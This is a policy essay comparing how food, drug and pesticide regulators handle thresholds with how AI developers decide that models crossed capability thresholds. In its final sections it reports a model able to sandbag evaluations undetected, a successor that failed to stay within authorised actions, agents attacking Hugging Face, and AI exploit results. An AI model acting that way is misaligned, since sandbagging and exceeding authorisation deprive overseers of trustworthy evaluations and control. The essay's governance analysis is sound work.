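For food additives, Congress had left regulators much less to decide. Under the Delaney clause, part of a 1958 amendment to US food law, no additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals. This was a red line that applied regardless of the dose, the benefits or any precautions.

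The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took saccharin off the list of substances "generally recognized as safe" in 1972 because it had increased bladder cancer in rats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A history of saccharin*. In 1977, Canadian researchers found the same effect in rats fed large amounts, and the FDA proposed a ban. Officials said the law left them no choice. American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine* recounts that in April the FDA offered to allow saccharin as tablets or powder, but not in prepared food and drink.

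That didn't satisfy the public, since saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the US market and many diabetics and dieters relied on it. In *Sack Saccharin*, the activist magazine Science for the People defended the clause and suggested that the FDA had expected the outcry and wanted Congress to change the law.

Congress left the clause in place but made an exception for saccharin. The *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which became law on 23 November, barred the FDA for 18 months from restricting saccharin on the basis of existing studies. The FDA could still act if a new study showed a danger. The Act required labels to warn that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals. It also ordered research into saccharin's risks and benefits, and let the health secretary change or remove the warning as knowledge improved.

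Congress kept renewing the suspension while the research continued. Official scientific concern grew in 1981, when the government's National Toxicology Program listed saccharin as "reasonably anticipated to be a human carcinogen", but people could still buy it.

Later research traced the tumours to crystals that formed in the rats' urine, which is chemically different from human urine, at high doses of saccharin. The crystals damaged the lining of the bladder, and its repeated regrowth led to cancer. Studies of people who used saccharin showed no clear sign of the same effect. The FDA formally withdrew its proposed ban in 1991, and the National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list in 2000. On 21 December that year, President Clinton signed a law ending the warning label, according to Food Engineering's *Congress clears saccharin* (2003).

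Congress's red line was meant to prevent cancer in humans, but the clause banned anything that caused cancer in an animal. Animal cancer was a reasonable proxy in 1958. When scientists later found a substance that caused cancer in rats but not in humans, the FDA had no power to consider why the rats had become ill. A red line for AI could have the same fault if it banned any model that copied itself to another computer during a test, and the test later proved to be badly designed. Legislators could allow a developer to challenge the test but not to argue that the model was too profitable to ban.

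When Congress suspended the FDA's proposed saccharin ban in 1977, nobody knew that the tumours would prove irrelevant to people. Congress took a chance with the health of millions of consumers, and the good outcome doesn't show that it was wiser than the FDA. If later studies had found the tumours relevant to people, the suspension would have become a famous example of politicians ignoring a warning.

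The warning label made that gamble easier to defend, because most of the people who took the risk also got the benefit. Someone who read the label could use sugar instead.

Congress removed the saccharin warning label 23 years after the proposed ban. It did so through a spending bill, without hearings, according to Packaging World's *Saccharin warning labels removed*. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that some studies still linked saccharin to cancer. The evidence favoured removal by then, but a hearing would have let the public see the objection answered. EPA kept saccharin on its list of hazardous substances for another ten years, according to Reason's *Saccharin Saga*.

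### Where the likeness to AI fails

Employers can measure benzene in the air, and a worker who breathes twice as much for the same time has had twice the exposure. AI capability has no comparable unit. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending only on how cheating was scored, and a model with twice the time horizon isn't known to be twice as dangerous. OSHA also extrapolated from deaths at high exposures to likely deaths at lower ones, while people who set AI thresholds usually have to extrapolate from practice attacks and minor incidents to disasters that haven't happened.

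Leukaemia was also a known disease with a known background rate, so the Ohio researchers could compare the nine workers who had died of it with the fewer than three deaths they would have expected. AI-assisted epidemics have no normal yearly number to use for such a comparison.

For the same reason, AI regulators can't rely much on a safeguard that Stevens recommended to OSHA, which was to medically test workers whose exposure was below the limit and tighten the limit if they began to fall ill. This works when harm builds up slowly and affects one person at a time. Monitoring could serve the same purpose for AI-assisted fraud, but the first clear sign that a threshold for biological capabilities was too lenient might be an epidemic.

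Benzene doesn't change, so OSHA's measurements from 1987 still apply to the benzene that workers breathe today. A test of an AI model may be out of date once the developer releases a new version or users find a better way to prompt the old one. A model's safeguards also have to withstand criminals looking for gaps, which workplace ventilation does not. The nine-year delay in regulating benzene was harmful, but the 1987 rule still dealt with the same hazard as the 1978 one. The first company thresholds for AI are only about three years old, and models have already passed many of the tests that companies once used to rule out danger.

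These differences make the burden of proof especially important. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, which it could do only after researchers had traced what happened to workers who had breathed benzene for years. An AI regulator with the same burden would probably fail to meet it for biological misuse, since nobody knows how often people would attempt an attack. Stevens pointed out that Congress had sometimes required opponents of a rule to prove that a substance was safe, but had not done so for OSHA. Legislators who want AI limits to take effect before harm occurs would have to put that burden on developers explicitly.

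## How regulators combined expert advice and votes on medicines, pesticides and food

In the United States, a company can't sell a new medicine until it has shown the FDA that the medicine is safe and effective, and the FDA often has outside experts vote on the evidence before it decides. Pesticide makers in the EU also have to prove their case, but national governments vote after the scientific agencies have reported. Delegates from around the world take scientific advice on traces of livestock drugs in meat, then try to agree on a limit. Each system has had a dispute that expert advice couldn't settle, over an Alzheimer's drug, a weedkiller and a feed additive that makes pigs leaner, respectively.

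### Medicines: a vote the agency can overrule

A company tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then in people. Phase 1 trials usually give it to a few dozen volunteers to look for harmful effects. Phase 2 trials look for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. In phase 3, researchers randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful phase 3 trials. The company sends the data to the FDA, whose own doctors and statisticians reanalyse the results and write reviews.

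The FDA can then convene an advisory committee of outside doctors and scientists, along with representatives of patients, consumers and industry. The members read briefing documents, question the company and the FDA's reviewers in public, and vote on questions the FDA has written. An FDA official makes the decision and must record the reasons for it, but doesn't have to follow the vote.

The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' advice. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and cited three other counts. A fifth count comes from *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*.

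| Period | What researchers counted | FDA agreed with the committee |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2006 | Decisions on new drugs | 72% |
| 2008–2015 | Committee votes | 78% |
| 2010–2021 | 298 votes on approvals and safety | 88% |
| 2017–2021 | 88 meetings on approvals and safety | 85% |
| 2017–2022 | 133 approval decisions | 86% |

These percentages make the committees look more influential than they may be, because the committees and the FDA both favour approval most of the time. In Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs, 71% of the votes were positive and the FDA eventually approved 78% of the drugs. If the two had been unrelated, they would still have agreed in

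0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22 ≈ 62%

of cases. The actual figure was 88%, so the votes and the decisions are clearly connected. That could be because the committee persuades the FDA, because it guesses what the FDA was going to do anyway, or because the FDA chooses the members and questions to get the answer it wants. Daval and colleagues raise all three possibilities, and their data can't separate them.

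The study of 2008 to 2015 found that the FDA was usually stricter than its advisers when they disagreed, while Daval and colleagues found that it was usually more lenient. Their counts for new drugs suggest a reason for the different findings.

| Disagreement | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, drug not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee against, drug approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

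(The later count leaves out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug had replaced.) After one year the FDA looks strict, because many drugs with a positive vote are still awaiting approval. It later approves most of those and some of the drugs its advisers rejected. Approvals after a negative vote typically came almost two years later, when the company may have had new evidence. In many of the 20 approvals, the FDA was therefore not rejecting the committee's advice, though it seldom asked the committee to look at the new evidence.

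When the FDA did ask its advisers to vote again, the second vote was useful. Committees voted twice on eight drugs. Six lost the first vote and won the second, and the FDA approved all eight. Going back to the advisers delayed the companies but didn't block their drugs.

The FDA now consults its committees much less often. It held 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, suggests that the FDA avoids calling its advisers back before controversial reversals to protect its reputation. That may be true in some cases, but the drop in meetings isn't evidence of motive, and the expense of preparing for them could also be a reason.

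### Aducanumab

The best-known departure concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from the US company Biogen. Biogen stopped its two phase 3 trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. After analysing more data, Biogen reported that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined about 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial, with the same design, showed no benefit.

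The FDA's committee met on 6 November 2020. The FDA and Biogen had written the briefing document together, and it took a favourable view of the drug, although the FDA's own statistical reviewer disagreed. The last question was whether the successful trial, in light of everything else, could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

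On 7 June 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, on a different legal standard called "accelerated approval". Under this standard, a company can show that a drug changes something measurable in the body that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, and then has to confirm the benefit in a later trial. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA accepted that removal as the predictor. The committee had never voted on whether removing amyloid was a good predictor, and an FDA official had told the members at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid in this way.

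Three members of the committee resigned within days. One was Aaron Kesselheim, who co-wrote the study of 409 meetings, so the study's criticism of the FDA comes partly from someone with a stake in the dispute. Its counts come from public records that anyone can check.

In July 2021, after approving the drug, the FDA narrowed its recommended use to patients in the early stages of the disease, and the agency's acting head asked for an independent investigation of its dealings with Biogen. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, said it would pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials, which removed most of the market. That December, two committees of the House of Representatives reported that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities", including contacts with Biogen that the FDA had failed to document. In January 2024 Biogen gave up the drug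 and ended the confirmatory trial. It said it was moving resources to other Alzheimer's treatments and denied that safety or effectiveness was the reason.

The FDA may have been partly right about amyloid. A related drug, lecanemab, also removes amyloid, and it modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial. In June 2023 a committee voted 6–0 that the trial confirmed a benefit, and the FDA gave lecanemab full approval the next month. The strongest complaint from the FDA's critics about aducanumab is that the agency changed the question after losing the vote. The FDA could have asked the committee whether removing amyloid predicted a benefit to patients well enough. An approval after that vote would have been easier to defend, whichever way the vote went.

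An AI company could make the same mistake. Suppose it asks outside experts whether its model is below the hacking threshold, and they vote that the evidence doesn't show that it is. The company then releases the model, arguing that a rival's model is just as capable. That argument might be reasonable, but the experts never considered it, and the public would remember that they voted no.

### Glyphosate: two kinds of cancer question

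Glyphosate is the weedkiller in Roundup and one of the most widely used herbicides in Europe. In March 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published its conclusion that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

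This is partly because the two bodies have different jobs. IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose. EFSA also has to assess risk, meaning whether the substance will do harm at the doses people receive. Hazard and risk can differ greatly. IARC puts processed meat in the same top category as tobacco because the evidence that each can cause cancer is convincing, although smoking kills far more people.

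But that can't be the whole explanation, because EFSA also judged the hazard and disagreed with IARC about it. So did the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), whose task was to classify the hazard alone. Its expert committee concluded by consensus in March 2017 that the evidence didn't justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/2324* (2017). The bodies also used different evidence. IARC relied on published research and included studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals. The EU agencies concentrated on glyphosate itself and gave weight to unpublished studies that manufacturers had paid for. IARC and the EU agencies also disagreed about whether glyphosate or chance explained the tumours in some animal studies.

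AI evaluators could easily have the same kind of argument. One group might report that a model can help someone make a virus, while another reports that the released version, with its safeguards, adds little danger. Both could be right, because the first finding is about hazard and the second is about risk. But if they disagreed about whether the model could help at all, that distinction wouldn't explain the disagreement, and someone would have to compare their tests.

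### Two renewals

The EU first approves a pesticide's active ingredient for at most ten years and can renew the approval for at most 15. The maker has to apply for renewal and supply the data, one or more national authorities write a draft assessment, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews it. The European Commission then proposes a decision, and officials from the member states vote. Approval or rejection requires a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither side reaches it, the governments vote again in an appeal committee.

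In May 2016 several governments first tried to settle the scientific disagreement by asking for ECHA's opinion before deciding, so the Commission extended the existing approval while they waited. By the time ECHA reported, more than a million Europeans had signed a petition for a ban.

A vote on 9 November 2017 on a five-year renewal produced no majority, and the appeal committee met on 27 November to consider the same proposal. According to the European Commission's *Summary Report* (2017), the committee's chairman asked what changes would win over the countries that hadn't supported it. One country asked for more attention to amateur gardeners and wildlife, and the chairman revised the text. Three others, which had abstained because they wanted a longer renewal, accepted five years as a compromise. Eighteen countries, with 65.71% of the population, voted in favour; nine, with 32.26%, voted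 against; and one abstained.

The majority was therefore 0.71 percentage points above the minimum. Germany, with about 16% of the population, had abstained on 9 November but now voted in favour, although the science had not changed. The proposal would have failed if Germany had abstained again. Its agriculture minister had decided to vote in favour over the environment minister's objections, and Chancellor Merkel publicly rebuked him for it.

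In 2023 there was no majority for or against renewing glyphosate's approval. According to Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023), Denmark, Spain, Poland and Sweden were among the countries that voted in favour in November. Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against, and Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands abstained. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's population, so their abstentions alone prevented either side from reaching the required 65%. The approval was about to expire and the Commission had a legal duty to decide, so it renewed the approval for ten years.

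Abstaining was convenient for those governments because a minister could tell farmers that the country hadn't opposed glyphosate and tell environmentalists that it hadn't supported it. An abstention makes both approval and rejection harder, because it keeps the country's population out of either majority. The Commission, which nobody elects directly, got the blame. Members of an international panel on AI thresholds would probably behave the same way under the same rule. They would be more accountable if they had to vote yes or no and give a reason.

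The European Commission explained both of its proposals in writing. In 2017 it chose five years because researchers were publishing new information on glyphosate "at an exceptionally high rate". In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2660* (2023), it again noted that research had intensified, but it chose ten years because two full assessments had found no reason to refuse approval and it didn't expect enough new evidence in the near term to change that. Either choice is defensible, but the Commission described the pace of research in much the same way both times and made the second period twice as long.

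The 2023 decision also lists several gaps in the assessment. EFSA couldn't complete its assessment of residues in crops grown on previously treated fields. There was no agreed method for measuring indirect effects on wildlife, such as the loss of plants that animals eat. Use by amateur gardeners wasn't assessed because the maker hadn't submitted it. These gaps didn't prevent approval, because the law requires only that at least one use of at least one product meet the criteria. The Commission told national authorities to examine the gaps when they authorise particular products. It also set maximum amounts per hectare and ruled out spraying crops just to control the timing of the harvest.

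A company could similarly approve an AI model after finding one safe use. That would be reasonable if it released the model only for that use, but reckless if it released the model to everyone before filling the gaps in the evidence.

### What happened when the approval ran out

The General Court explained in *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission* (2025) that expiry dates are meant to avoid keeping a substance on the market that may turn out to be too dangerous. In practice, the dates have been postponed. Glyphosate's first approval began in July 2002 and should have lasted ten years, but repeated extensions kept it in force until December 2017. The 2017 renewal was for five years but was extended to six because EFSA's review was late. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year*, the governments couldn't produce a majority for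 that extension either.

The law allows such an extension only if the delay is beyond the applicant's control. Aurelia Stiftung, a German foundation that works to protect bees, argued that gaps in the makers' data had contributed to the delay, and asked the Commission to review the extension. The Commission refused. In November 2025 the General Court annulled that refusal because the Commission had never properly examined the applicant's part in the delay.

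The extension had ended almost two years earlier, so the ruling did not take glyphosate off the market. In September 2026 the foundation Aurelia Stiftung sued again over the Commission's failure to act on the judgment, according to its press release *Glyphosat* (2026).

Challenges to the ten-year renewal itself have gone worse. On 4 November 2026 the General Court rejected one by the campaign group Antidote Europe. European Law Blog's *A Toxic Relationship?* criticises how narrow such cases are. A group can challenge only the Commission's refusal to review its decision, not the decision itself, and can't introduce evidence it left out of its original request. Agir pour l'Environnement, one of the groups that brought another case, said in *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026) that the judges had still not ruled by 30 October 2026.

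The Commission can also reopen an approval at any time if new evidence appears, and it may have to consider doing so for glyphosate. Nacer (2026), in *Glyphosate : une institution scientifique américaine confirme sa cancérogénicité*, reports that a US federal research institute published a large reassessment in November and found that glyphosate causes cancer. If other experts accept that finding, the Commission's expectation that little would change in the near term will have proved wrong after three years.

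The EU may weaken the expiry dates on pesticide approvals generally. Moreau (2026) reports in *«La parole des scientifiques est bafouée»* that member states agreed at the end of September 2026 on a reform that would extend many approvals by several years. The European Parliament has postponed until 2027 its vote on unlimited approvals, according to Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026), after 52 scientific and medical societies asked for an independent evaluation of the plan.

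An expiry date on permission to deploy an AI model needs a rule for what happens if the review is late. If permission continues, the company gains from every delay, including delays it causes. Limiting deployment to vetted customers until the review is finished would instead give the company a reason to supply complete data early. This wouldn't work for a model whose weights are already public.

### Ractopamine: a consensus body takes a vote

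Farmers feed ractopamine to pigs and cattle to produce leaner meat. The United States, Brazil and Canada allow it, but the EU and China ban it. The question of how much of it may remain in meat went to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies set up to write international food standards.

Codex doesn't decide whether a country may use a drug. It sets only the highest acceptable residue, on the advice of a committee of independent scientists. For ractopamine, the scientists judged that a person could safely consume up to 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight every day, or 60 micrograms for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. The limits that Codex considered, as UN News (2012) gives them, were 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. Someone who ate 300 grams of muscle, 100 of liver and 50 of kidney in a day, all at the limit, would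 consume

0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.05 × 90 = 11.5 micrograms,

about a fifth of the safe amount.

Codex seeks consensus, as standards committees generally do, but delegates had failed to agree on the limits in 2010 and again in 2011, despite mediation. Ghana asked for a vote at a meeting in Rome on 5 July 2012. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), the US delegation's account, records three ballots. Delegates voted 92–41 to keep the voting secret, as the EU had requested, 68–64 to hold a vote on the limits, and 69–67 to adopt them. The final vote would have been a tie if one country had switched sides. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* gives the same final count and also reports seven abstentions.

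The opposition was partly scientific, although the US delegation thought that the scientific questions had been resolved and that the opposition came mainly from consumer concerns. In 2009 EFSA had concluded that nobody could derive a safe daily amount from the available data, partly because the key human study had only six volunteers. Many opponents also objected to using drugs to promote growth at all, and a better study would not have changed their minds. The scientific committee could not consider that objection, because its job was to say how much residue was safe.

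Countries fought for years over the ractopamine residue limit because the World Trade Organization (WTO) treats Codex standards as a reference. A country with a stricter rule may have to justify it scientifically, so the limit would make bans easier to challenge, as Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* points out. Countries that might have accepted an advisory number had a strong reason to block one that exporters could use against them. Standards bodies that write tests or thresholds for AI should expect similar resistance once a law or trade agreement refers to their work.

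In its *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), the EU called the process regrettable and argued that standards need universal acceptance if they are to apply universally. In October the Council of the European Union (2012) complained again about a majority of "merely two votes". The USDA report, from the winning side, welcomes the limits but says that voting should be a rare exception. The US feed industry claimed that this was only the third vote in Codex's 49 years, according to All About Feed's *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments* (2012).

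The standard remains in place, but it did not resolve the disagreement. The EU and China kept their bans, and in early 2013 Russia stopped importing US beef and pork because of the drug. By 2020 the largest US pork companies had told their farmers to stop using ractopamine so that they could sell to China. The importers' ban therefore changed American practice more than the Codex limit changed the importers' rules. Taiwan, however, allowed residues in imported beef in 2012 and in pork from 2021, and voters narrowly rejected a proposal to reverse the decision on pork.

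There was a precedent in 1995, when Codex adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The United States and Canada then won a WTO case against the EU's ban on beef treated with them, but the EU kept the ban and accepted higher tariffs on its exports.

Delegates were still willing to vote after the narrow result. At the same 2012 meeting, the EU had opposed even a scientific assessment of a similar drug, zilpaterol, saying that it would block consensus in any case. Codex went ahead with the assessment and adopted limits for zilpaterol by a vote in 2023.

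### Comparing the three

| | Aducanumab | Glyphosate | Ractopamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assessed the evidence | FDA reviewers and an outside committee | National authorities, EFSA and ECHA | A committee of independent scientists |
| Who decided | The FDA | Member states in 2017, the Commission in 2023 | Codex delegates, by secret ballot |
| Did the decision follow the advice? | No | Yes, though IARC disagreed | Yes, though EFSA disagreed |
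| Did the deciders have to give reasons? | Yes | The Commission did, but governments did not | No |
| What could reopen it | A failed confirmatory trial or new safety data | The expiry date, new evidence or a request for review | A new assessment and another decision by Codex |
| Result | Withdrawn after less than three years | Approved until December 2033, with court cases continuing | Still a standard, but major importers kept their bans |

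The decision that went against the regulator's advisers was the least durable. The FDA published its reasons, but this did not make the decision last. Medicare and many doctors had heard the committee's answer to the original question and had no equivalent answer to the new one.

Following the advice didn't produce trust either. Codex and the Commission both had scientific support but still faced years of opposition, much of it about matters the scientists weren't asked to assess, such as farming methods, wildlife and trade. Their decisions lasted because the rules provided for disagreement by allowing Codex to vote and requiring the Commission to decide. Without such a rule, the status quo continues, which for AI could mean either that a model stays on sale or that it never goes on sale. Whoever sets up a threshold panel should choose the default openly.

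The 2017 renewal came closest to a settlement. The chairman asked opponents what they needed and changed the text for one of them, and the shorter renewal period meant a second decision would come sooner. This worked because the countries disagreed about the number of years, which they could compromise on. Nine countries still voted against the renewal.

EU countries could also accept the result more easily because they can restrict particular products at home. This power has limits, and a Luxembourg court struck down that country's complete ban in 2023. An international AI threshold could similarly serve as a minimum that governments are free to tighten. But a government with stricter rules would need to be able to keep out foreign models, which is much harder than blocking pork imports.

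These explanations are plausible, but three cases can't establish them. All three are famous because they went badly, while most decisions attract no attention. The 2012 Codex meeting that split over ractopamine also adopted more than 270 limits for pesticide residues, and the FDA agrees with its committees most of the time. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature, since a drug for a serious disease has different supporters from a weedkiller. Nobody measured trust before and after the decisions, so it has to be inferred from resignations and lawsuits. The fact that a decision lasted also doesn't show that it was right.

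Ordinary decisions would be better evidence about the value of outside advice than the aducanumab case. Of the new drugs in Daval and colleagues' data, the FDA eventually approved 142 after a positive vote and 20 after a negative one. Researchers could check whether companies or the FDA later withdrew a larger share of the 20 than of the 142, or added serious warnings to them more often. With so few drugs in the smaller group, only a large difference would be detectable.

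## How AI developers have decided that a threshold was crossed

The people who write an AI developer's thresholds, test its models and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold usually all work for the developer. At the FDA, by contrast, outside advisers vote in public, and the agency has to record its reasons if it overrules them.

### Who decides inside a company

At OpenAI, technical staff test a model and report on its abilities and safeguards. A group of senior employees, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the reports and advises on how to classify the model and whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company's leaders then decide and can reject the advice. The board can reverse their decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand information.

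Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold. They shared their reasoning with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Version 3 of the policy, in force since February 2026, added regular Risk Reports, and outside reviewers have examined parts of them. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must accept the case for a model's safeguards before general release.

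Outsiders mostly advise on these decisions. OpenAI, for example, describes independent tests as a supplement to those it runs under its own framework. None of the three companies votes in public, so outsiders wouldn't normally learn if executives rejected a recommendation.

### Treating a model as over the threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had. The threshold was the ability to substantially help someone with a basic science education obtain, make or use weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers virology tasks, attempts to evade DNA screening, red-teaming by experts and an uplift trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. In that trial, participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%.

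A good written plan doesn't prove that a novice could carry it out, and Anthropic concluded only that it couldn't rule out the dangerous level of uplift. Its policy required it to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless testing showed that the model was clearly below it. Experts interpreted the test results, but the decision depended on this burden of proof, which Anthropic had chosen beforehand. The company then added filters for weapons-related conversations and tightened security against theft of the model's weights.

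The laboratory trial with 153 novices, which began the next month, found no clear uplift in hands-on work. That doesn't make the decision wrong, because Anthropic had to act before anyone had the result.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. It rated the product "High" for biology, a level that requires extra safeguards before release. A model is rated High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the baseline from changing. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met the definition and applied the rating as a precaution. In February 2026 it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, by rating it High for hacking.

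All three products went on sale, so precaution cost the companies some safeguards but not the launch. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose extra safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if a model really were over the threshold. They are worth their cost if the chance that it is over exceeds

$20 million ÷ $1 billion = 2%.

If precaution meant withholding the model and losing $500 million, the chance would have to exceed 50%. The company's executives might want even stronger evidence, because the company would bear that loss while other people would suffer most of the harm. A company's willingness to accept a precautionary rating that still allows a launch is therefore weak evidence that it would accept one that blocked a launch.

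### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI's top capability level, "Critical", requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out this level of hacking ability in an unreleased model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training.

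OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives Astra's early results as a reason for tightening safeguards throughout training, along with the July attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI agents, in which Astra had no part.

On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met the threshold. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

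Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and separately gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

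This is much stronger evidence than a test score because the targets were real software. But the threshold refers to "many" systems and the announcement describes a few, so OpenAI's staff had to judge that success on those targets would carry over to others. Their judgement was reasonable, and if it was wrong, the result would have been too much protection rather than too little.

The safeguard judgement is harder to assess. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping hackers, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker's attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

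1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, including automatic classifiers and extra restrictions on suspicious accounts. Still, the figure shows why the company couldn't rely on refusals alone. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give people doing defensive work access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

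OpenAI then judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It doesn't specify how unlikely such harm must be, so the company's executives decided what risk was tolerable without having to state a probability.

When Astra was released on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) warned that the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the company's monitors noticing, at least when testers told it to try. This ability can't undermine the finding that Astra broke into real software, but it would make it harder to trust a finding that a similar model was below a threshold.

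### A limit on behaviour

Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

This limit concerned what the model would do without permission. A capability threshold wouldn't have covered that, because a weaker model could fail where a very able one passed. If OpenAI could release the model after correcting the behaviour, the limit wasn't a red line either. Such a limit needs an acceptable failure rate, which has to be very low for a model that handles millions of tasks a day.

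### Below the higher weapons threshold

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that can help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1 and released Claude Fable 5.1 more widely with safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic says it also treated a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities.

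The finding on CB-2 was based mainly on expert judgement. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence, found that most of the case rested on exercises in which people worked with the model and judged its strategic advice, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. These exercises can reveal weaknesses that an automatic test would miss, but they are slow and hard for others to repeat, and a different panel might have set a different standard for an expert-level idea.

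The wording of the threshold also mattered. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 once focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The revised threshold requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model can help a team a great deal without being able to replace its best scientist. In June 2026, after the revision, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still judged that it hadn't crossed CB-2. That judgement would have been harder to defend under the earlier wording.

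### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a test of whether AI has helped double the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth of improvement at the earlier rate. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this finding on its expectations for future models, which its policy allows. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold by itself.

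The forecast followed a disagreement about measurements. In August, Anthropic had reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

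A gap of 0.03 means little when the measurement is so rough. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR separately estimated the recent speed-up at about a factor of two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Both answers fit that range, so someone had to choose between them. Relying on forecasts allowed Anthropic to act before the data were conclusive, which makes sense when test scores measure research done months earlier. The drawback is that outsiders can't examine the forecasts.

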